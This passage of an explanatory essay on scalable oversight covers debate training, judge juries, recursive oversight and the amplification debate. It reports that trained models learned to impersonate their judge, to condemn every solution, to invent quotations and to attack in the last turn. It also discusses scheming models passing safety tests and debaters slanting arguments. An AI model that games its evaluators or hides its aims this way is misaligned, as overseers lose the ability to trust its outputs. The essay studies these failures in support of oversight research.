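The experiments described so far did not train debaters on the judge's verdicts, so the debaters could not learn the judge's blind spots through training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement in judges' accuracy from training debaters, on QuALITY questions with each debater assigned a side.

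Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a case closer to ordinary training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and stayed the same throughout. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

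When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same policy also learned to play a critic. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. Peak accuracy was only about two points higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without debate. A model trained directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training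 on correct answers.

These results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think training on debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. But a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, letting the solver reply to the critic in extra rounds kept both the judge's performance and the solver's accuracy higher. Elasky and colleagues found little value in rebuttals, but they did not train the debaters. However, critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations, and solvers answered them in capital letters.

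Another test compared the critic's ability to recognise correct solutions with its ability to convince the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from. Either way, an assistant that can recognise the correct verdict will not necessarily convince the judge of it.

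Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw the exploitation more clearly in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained two copies of a Qwen model, a solver and a critic, to debate mathematics problems before a weaker Llama judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than with consultancy but less than with training on correct answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything forcefully. In longer debates, it sometimes endorsed a solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

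A solver can improve even as its judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference between how often the judge approves right and wrong answers, a − q in the earlier formula. Suppose the judge's approval rate falls from 90% to 40% for right answers and from 50% to 5% for wrong ones. The difference shrinks only from 40 points to 35, so training still favors right answers almost as strongly. But the judge now rejects 60% of right answers, up from 10%, so its individual verdicts on them are unreliable.

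The results come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Both teams still found that an unrestricted critic learns to exploit a weak judge.

Two smaller studies suggest that opposition helps, but not necessarily for the reasons debate theory gives. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding questions and kept the one the judge liked best. This lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when there was a critic. Optimising the critic as well brought no significant gain.

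*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports that as the agent grew more capable, a fixed judge became less accurate with consultancy but not with debate. However, debate did barely better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random parts of the image. The opposing debater seemed to make the judge harder to exploit without helping it work through a difficult argument.

### Errors that judges share

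Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. suggest using varied juries and warn that a larger panel does not help if its members share a bias. Safety depends on how a jury performs on the claims an opponent would choose to exploit it, which average accuracy may not show.

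Carro and colleagues tested parts of this proposal on fixed debates. They gave some model judges a correct belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the correct belief gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the false belief changed its mind 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven varied judges did better, improving from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. These judges differed in both model and persona, so either could explain the improvement.

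Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best judge alone, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes.

### Experiments with actual recursion

Recursion requires someone to split the question and settle the parts, whereas a rebuttal adds another round about the same answer. Guan and Hou tried recursion by training models on prover-estimator debate about QuALITY questions, and used a stronger model to check the last sub-claim.

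Training barely changed the prover's behaviour, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In one debate, the sub-claims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator put nearly all its probabilities close to 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. But most of their experiments used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest model had only eight billion. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments. The study shows that recursive training can fail for ordinary practical reasons, but it provides little evidence about models that can divide up a question sensibly.

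Engels and colleagues (2025) studied *nested oversight*, in which each system supervises a stronger one, which then supervises the next. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, Engels's team compared debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game, measuring differences in ability on the Elo scale used in chess. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger. A developer could add intermediate supervisors to make each gap smaller, but every link would have to work. If each of five links independently worked 90% of the time, the chain would work only 59% of the time.

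## Does recursion remove the knowledge gap or move it?

A chain of overseers can fail at any link, so a better final verdict does not show where the remaining ignorance lies. There are three possibilities:

- Recursion *removes* the knowledge gap if the overseer can reach every fact that bears on an output's quality and that the model can use.
- Recursion *moves* the gap if the same ignorance reappears at another step and lets just as many bad outputs through.
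- Recursion *shrinks* the gap if fewer bad outputs get through, by an amount that depends on the task.

Researchers can test these claims on tasks where experts know the answers. Suppose an unaided rater approves 60 of 100 outputs with flaws the model can recognise. If the amplified overseer approves none, the gap has closed, at least for these outputs. If it approves 20, the gap has shrunk by two thirds. If it still approves 60, but now because of mistakes about sub-questions, the gap has moved. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute propose experiments of this kind in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Non-experts would do tasks that only experts can judge well, and researchers would measure how much each oversight scheme helped them.

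In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano doubts that any of the practical schemes he lists would capture everything the model knows without some additional mechanism. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes such schemes as shifting the burden of evaluation. In debate, a person judges competing explanations, while in recursive reward modeling trained evaluators do part of the judging.

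The knowledge gap could reappear at five steps: choosing the sub-questions, judging the smallest ones, trusting the assistants, combining the answers, and training the next model to match the amplified overseer.

### Choosing the sub-questions

To split the evaluation of a literature review into smaller questions, a person has to know which details decide whether the review is good, and the model that wrote it may know this better. If nobody asks about omitted studies, for instance, every answer the person receives can still be correct, so the missing question is hard to notice. But the questions are written down, and a colleague can check them for gaps, which is impossible when a rater just gives the review 7 out of 10.

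*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns that some tasks do not split naturally, and that splitting them can cause new failures when the parts are vague or lose their context. For example, an assistant might confirm that chapter 4 describes a trial accurately, without knowing that the chapter uses the trial, which studied adults, to recommend a dose for children.

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's scheme in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Christiano's replies alongside. One of his examples, a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, shows why checking that a program does its job is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. Anyone can run the program and count its moves, but few people would think to ask whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

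Christiano answered that the overseer should be smarter than the agent and have some insight into its thinking, perhaps through a second model that shares the agent's weights and explains its actions. This is informed oversight, which he treats as a hard problem that remains even if amplification works. Splitting up a question is not enough for the person to learn which question is missing.

### Judging the smallest questions

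Recursion ends with sub-questions that a person answers directly, and existing schemes assume that one person can answer each of them clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues consider a team that has to estimate whether a new AI model is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. One sub-question might be how much an experiment on a different, specially built model reveals about the new one. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

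*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal results on debate treat people's judgements as the definition of a correct answer. The paper instead allows the person to be wrong. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and anyone applying them has to supply limits for both rates.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct training on human feedback is insufficient for hard-to-supervise tasks, because approval does not show that the work is correct. They therefore do not conclude that developers should go back to ordinary ratings. They think splitting a task still helps as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true of alignment research.

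Splitting a judgment into easier parts does not always make it more accurate, though. Suppose a person judges whole safety assessments correctly 60% of the time, and each of ten parts correctly 90% of the time. If one mistake is enough to make the verdict wrong, splitting makes the result worse, because the person gets all ten parts right only 35% of the time. If the verdict stays correct with up to two mistakes, it will be right 93% of the time. The theorists' stability condition therefore matters outside formal debates too.

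Raters' mistakes on small questions are usually easier to find than mistakes in an overall rating. A team can check for them by giving the same question to several people or by mixing in questions with known answers. Neither method catches a mistake that all the raters make on a question whose answer isn't known.

### Trusting the assistants

A person who reads 20 answers from assistants also has to know which to believe. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied this with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The raters could edit these answers and had to supply the missing ones. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common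 answer.

| Questions | People right without help | People right when Gemini split the task |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 84.9% |

People did better overall because their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini got right. But they corrected far fewer of its errors, and correcting errors is the main reason to have an overseer. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The study compared groups of answers but did not establish that the help caused the differences. The assistant had no web search, while the version of Gemini it was compared with could search on two of the eight datasets.

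A second model may be a poor substitute for an independent person. Two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and those of unaided people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. Unaided people were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and model answers, but on average these did no better than always using the more accurate source.

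A rater can have the right answer available and still not recognize it. The resulting error can be harder to notice than a mistake in an unaided rating, because the rater's agreement with the assistant looks like confirmation. Asking raters for their own answer before they see the assistant's would at least reveal when the assistant had changed their minds.

In *Godzilla Strategies*, John Wentworth objects to plans that rely mainly on one AI to protect people from another. He counts among them most of the proposals in the 2020 overview that described iterated amplification. He accepts that such a plan might have a decent chance if researchers had excellent tools for interpreting what happens inside a model. Another idea in the discussion is to use hundreds or thousands of safeguards, each of which works only occasionally. If 100 safeguards each caught 5% of dangerous actions independently,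 together they would catch 99.4%, but if they all caught the same 5%, 100 would be no better than one.

### Combining the answers

Evidence has the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine AI agents writing ten research papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely, but all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

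An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the team starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming. A safe model would produce a favourable result in every paper, while a scheming model would do so in each paper half of the time. If the papers were independent, a scheming model would produce ten favourable results once in 1,024 attempts. After seeing ten favourable results, the team would therefore lower its probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

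Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming model would then pass every test. If the theory is true, it passes each test with probability 4/9. Looked at alone, each paper is as informative as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 is still 50%. But the probability that a scheming model passes all ten tests is now

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.1003$$

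and the probability that the model is scheming, given ten favourable results, is 0.1003/(1 + 0.1003), or about 9.1%.

| Favourable papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability of scheming with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 30 | about one in a billion | 9.1% |

A team that treats the ten papers as independent therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 90. Twenty more papers that use the same theory would make the team much more confident but hardly reduce the true risk.

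In this example, every sub-question has been answered correctly. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find that each result was reported correctly and given the right weight. But to combine the results, somebody has to know that the papers share an assumption and how likely it is to be false. The agents may not point this out, since they have the same weights and training, and the human reviewers may share a bias that keeps them from noticing it too.

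Looking for links between pairs of papers may not be enough. If a third coin shows heads when the first two match and tails when they differ, any two of the coins look unrelated, but together they determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it could not would fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight schemes do not handle this problem well, because most of them combine sub-answers in a simple way. Debate, for instance, treats them as steps in a deductive argument. An agent could pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the team would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. Another agent would test these studies by trying to predict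 the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but if the original conclusions shared a mistake, a faithful condensed version would repeat it.

Splitting up the assessment makes a shared assumption easier to look for than in a single overall rating. Reviewers can list what each paper depends on, and safety engineers already use networks of probabilities to map such connections. Once someone identifies the assumption, the team can investigate it as another sub-question.

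### Training the next model

After the person and the assistants have worked out good answers as a team, the next model has to learn to give such answers alone. The developer needs to know that the model behaves as the team would, even on questions nobody checks, but no one knows this directly. The developer can compare some of the model's answers with the team's slower ones, which is a better check on typical quality than one person's rating. But if the model departs from the team's answers on one question in 1,000, a developer who makes 300 comparisons has a 74% chance of seeing no departure.

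Yudkowsky argues that how a copy is imperfect matters a great deal. A copy that behaved exactly like a slightly less intelligent version of a trustworthy person would probably be safe, but one that people merely could not tell apart from that person might have any harmful property that people cannot detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible. He hopes to train imperfect copies that make many mistakes but do not pursue harmful aims, and he relies on informed oversight and on methods for preventing rare, serious failures. He writes that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

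The two also disagree about how a developer would discover that training had gone wrong. Christiano compares amplification to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and uses the better network to search again. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo has an outside measure of success, because someone wins each game. In amplification, the only measure is the amplified overseer's opinion, and the overseer could settle on a wrong answer. Christiano accepts that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expects people to reach good enough answers eventually.

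### When the verdict is right but the argument is slanted

A debate can also reach the right verdict while influencing the judge in ways nobody asked for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can show that it is unsafe using only accurate evidence, but choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge never asked about the cause and may not notice the suggestion.

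The paper analyses this mathematically for a version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater reports many probabilities. The debater can shift each report by an amount too small for the opponent to challenge successfully. These shifts hardly affect who wins, but the information they carry accumulates over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over a series of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the opponent can detect a persistent shift about a tenth the size of one it could challenge in a single round. This method requires more work from the judge and limits only the kind of leak they studied. An overseer could therefore know everything relevant about the answer but not know why the debater chose those arguments for it.

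### Do good parts make a good whole?

Yudkowsky doubts that many small pieces of reasoning add up to real understanding. He imagines a series of people who each know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work that evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on a good grasp of calculus. They might succeed by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understands. But then their good intentions would not make the program safe, because none of them could tell whether it was doing harm.

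He compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Even if the room can order a meal, the person inside cannot make it order the food they like.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but he argues that systems become dangerous because of specific pressures, such as training that rewards a harmful strategy. His plan is to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that increase ability without adding such pressures, and repeat. Both accept that if a powerful system learned to win the approval of its human members, it could manipulate them, and the original problem would return. Christiano thinks their real disagreement is about whether intellectual work can be split up. He hoped to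 settle this with experiments on simple tasks where the two expected different results.

Human organisations provide some evidence for each side. Production lines show that people can divide certain kinds of work very well. But a general method for overseeing AI has to divide almost every problem it is used on, and one part that is hard to divide can make the whole answer wrong. Copies of a single model would avoid office politics but could still pass on persuasive mistakes. In a large tree of questions, a claim can reach the top even if it is false, as long as readers at each level find it worth repeating.

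Christiano presents his approach as a concrete but unfinished strategy. He argues that researchers can name and work on its remaining difficulties, most of which would also affect the alternatives. Yudkowsky thinks the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Even so, he considers directly addressing any one difficulty a large and unusual accomplishment, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

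Both are partly right. Knowing where the ignorance lies is useful when someone can act on it. For example, a team could test the theory behind the ten papers once they had noticed it. This knowledge is much less useful when what's missing is a question nobody has thought to ask.

### Oversight as a matter of degree

An overseer may not need to know everything to influence a model's behavior. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposes that even a small chance of detecting a forbidden action can deter a model from it if the penalty is large. The overseer makes the penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, so that a forbidden action has a negative expected reward. Saunders cites Jeremy Bentham, who argued that punishments should become more severe as they become less certain.

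Take the earlier example of an original story worth 6 points and a copy that reads like a 9. Suppose each earns that many points, and the overseer detects copying once in 1,000 cases. With a penalty of 3,000 points, a copied story would earn on average

$$0.999 \times 9 - 0.001 \times 3{,}000 \approx 5.99$$

which is slightly less than an original earns. The overseer would still miss 99.9% of copies, but a model that understood the rule would have no reason to make them.

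This works only if the check rarely flags original work. If it also flagged one original story in 1,000, originals would score about 3 points on average, and copying would again score higher. The check may also go a long time in training without detecting a copy, and a model that learns only from the rewards it has received would never learn about the penalty. If the overseer has no chance of detecting a flaw, even a very large penalty won't deter the model.
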